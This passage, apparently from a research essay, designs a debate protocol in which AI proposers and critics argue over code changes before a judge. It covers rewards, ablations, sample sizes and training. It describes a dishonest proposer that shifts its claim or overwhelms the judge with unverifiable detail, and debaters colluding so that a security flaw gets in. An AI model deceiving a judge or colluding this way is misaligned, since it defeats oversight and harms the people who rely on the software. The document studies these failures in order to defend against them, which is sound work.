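If the critic objects, the winner earns 1 and the loser 0, and an undecided debate earns each of them 0.1. The reward for agreeing needs more care. Suppose objections succeed against 80% of faulty changes and 10% of correct ones, and ignore undecided debates for simplicity. A critic that thinks a change is faulty with probability x can expect to earn

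0.8x + 0.1(1 − x) = 0.1 + 0.7x

by objecting. If a wrong acceptance is nine times as bad as a wrong rejection, the critic should object whenever x is above 0.1. Agreement should therefore earn 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.17. If it earned 0.5, the critic would keep quiet until it thought a fault more likely than not (x above 0.57). Developers would have to measure the two success rates and adjust the reward as training changed them.

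### One code change, two proposers

Suppose the change saves customer lists to a file. The proposer claims that, with the software installed on the server, the change "saves any list of customers without losing a record".

Suppose the proposer is honest and the critic raises two objections. The first is that the function crashes on an empty list. As evidence, the critic cites the documentation for a library the function uses, which says that the library rejects empty lists. The proposer answers that this documentation is for version 2, while the server has version 3. The judge checks the server's version, runs the function on an empty list and finds that it works.

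The second objection is that two employees who save at the same moment could overwrite each other's records, since the function doesn't lock the file. The proposer points to a lock in the code that calls the function. The judge finds the lock, runs a test with two simultaneous saves, and accepts the change. If the judge couldn't run that test, this answer would remain unchecked, the verdict would be "not decided", and developers would lose a good change.

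**A dishonest proposer.** This time the server has version 2, and the proposer knows it. When the critic raises the first objection, the proposer says that its claim was never about empty lists. The critic asks the saved copy whether "any list" includes an empty one, and the copy answers yes. The proposer must now defend its original claim, so it cites the documentation for version 3. The judge looks up the installed version, runs the function, sees it crash and gives the verdict "faulty".

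A more skilful proposer might avoid any statement that a single test can disprove. Suppose the critic demands proof that simultaneous saves are safe, citing a similar function that lost two records last month. The proposer replies with several hundred small claims about timing, and neither the critic nor the judge can find the false one. The answer is unchecked, so the verdict is "not decided" and the change stays out of use.

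The protocol fails if the critic overlooks the empty list and agrees, and the project's tests don't include an empty list. The judge then accepts a faulty change even though everyone has followed the rules.

### Removing one rule at a time

To find out which rules matter, developers could compare the full protocol with versions that each lack one rule. The models, code changes and word limits should be the same in every version.

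| Rule removed | What happens instead | What should increase if the rule helps |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed claim | The proposer may reword its claim | Wrong acceptances |
| Freedom to agree | The critic must oppose every change | Wrong rejections and undecided cases |
| Demand for proof | Only a demonstrated failure counts as an objection | Wrong acceptances of faults that no simple test exposes |
| Checkable faults | The judge deals with evasion unaided | Wrong acceptances, especially after training |
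| Ruling on each objection | The judge gives only a final verdict | Both kinds of error |
| "Not decided" | The judge must accept or reject | Wrong acceptances or wrong rejections, depending on the judge |

Two rules may have the same effect. If a fixed claim and the list of faults can each stop a proposer from changing its story, removing only one will make little difference, and developers might wrongly conclude that neither helps. So the test should include a version with neither rule. It should also include consultancy and an ordinary debate with none of the six rules, because the full protocol could be worse than a simpler one.

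Developers need to report undecided cases separately, because a judge that never decides makes no wrong acceptances but is useless. When they add up the total harm from errors, they should count an undecided verdict on a correct change as a wrong rejection, because in both cases nobody uses the change.

The changes need known answers, which the debaters and the judge must not see. Someone should check these answers before the experiment, given how many faulty tasks auditors found in BigCodeBench. It would also be sensible to test the judge on its own by giving it debates with deliberate faults and counting how many of the faults it recognises. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2025) similarly had language models score debates between people and models, and compared their scores with those of human annotators.

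### How many judgments would the test need?

Suppose the full protocol wrongly accepts 20% of faulty changes and a version without one rule accepts 30%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

judgments, where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. Here that is 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.1² ≈ 291.

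Only faulty changes can lead to wrong acceptances, so all 291 must be faulty. Detecting the same difference in wrong rejections takes another 291 changes, all correct. Testing the full protocol and the six reduced versions would therefore take 7 × 2 × 291 = 4,074 judgments. If a quarter of the available changes were faulty, developers would have to collect 1,164 changes to get 291 faulty ones.

Some adjustments raise or lower these figures.

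- With six comparisons, one may look significant by chance. Dividing the 5% level by six guards against this but raises 291 to about 449.
- AI judges can assess the same changes under every version. Suppose two versions give different verdicts on 20% of faulty changes, with the full protocol right in 15% and the other version right in 5%. The comparison then needs only about 155 changes.
- A person would remember a change, so different people should judge it under different versions. Verdicts from the same person also tend to resemble each other. If each person gives ten verdicts with a correlation of 0.05, the number rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45, from 291 to about 422.

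A smaller study could still detect a large effect. But if it found no significant difference between two versions, that would be weak evidence that the rule was unnecessary.

### Debaters trained against the rules

An experiment with untrained debaters can't show whether a rule will still work when debaters try to get round it. To test this, developers would train the debaters on the verdicts and regularly test them on new changes with known answers. The important measure is how much the rate of wrong acceptances rises during training. A version of the protocol whose rate goes from 10% to 12% is more useful than one whose rate goes from 8% to 30%.

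*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* offers a model for such an experiment, with a frozen judge and true answers that the training never uses. It also shows why comparisons at a fixed number of training steps can mislead. The team used a learning rate four times smaller for debate to keep training stable, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. Debate therefore took longer to reach its best accuracy. A fair comparison would train each version until it stopped improving, and then long enough to see whether its judge began to fail.

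Thousands of judgments from one training run can't replace several runs, because another run of the same version may end differently. If final error rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of five points, developers need about five runs of each version, or 35 runs for seven versions, for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference. To save money, they could first test all the versions with untrained debaters and train only on the most promising ones. But they should keep the list of faults in the second stage even if it makes no difference in the first, because untrained debaters may have little reason to commit those faults.

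### What rules cannot supply

Sadek and colleagues think a debater should follow the rules out of commitment to the truth, and not by luck or duplicity. According to Oruç and colleagues, munāẓara scholars expected students to study and practise the rules until these became part of their character. A student deserved to be called a *munāẓir* (arguer) instead of a *mujādil* (quarreller) only after reaching that point.

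Human disputants also had teachers who could correct them and colleagues who would remember if they cheated. AI training shapes character too, in the sense that it creates lasting habits, but they are whatever habits were rewarded.

Developers could try to give AI debaters a reputation by recording their false statements over many debates and trusting those with worse records less. This would work better for a finished system than for one still in training, because each update changes the model, so its record would partly describe an earlier version.

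Both debaters may be the same system. The word munāẓara is related to *naẓīr*, a counterpart or equal, and Sadek and colleagues describe munāẓara as a debate between equals. In the DeepMind experiments, both debaters shared the same weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour), so they had similar abilities, as prover-estimator debate requires. But a model that fails to handle empty lists when it writes a program may also miss that fault when it checks the program. Developers could measure this by having a critic from another company examine the same changes and counting the faults that only that critic finds.

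More seriously, the two debaters could learn to cooperate against the judge. Under the rewards proposed above, they earn a total of 1.17 when the critic agrees and the judge accepts the change, but only 1 when they argue until the judge decides. Debaters that share weights don't necessarily maximise this total, since training can reward each role separately. But a model with an aim beyond the debate, such as getting a security flaw into the software, could agree to its own faulty changes and accept the lower reward as a critic.

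The rules of debate offer little protection here because they rely on the critic to object. Developers would need outside checks, such as planting known faults to see whether the critic reports them, or having experts fully review some accepted changes. If experts review a random 5% and recognise every fault they see, the chance that they catch at least one of n faulty changes is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which reaches 95% only after 59 faulty changes. That may be soon enough to correct a tendency towards careless work, but a single security flaw could cause harm well before then.
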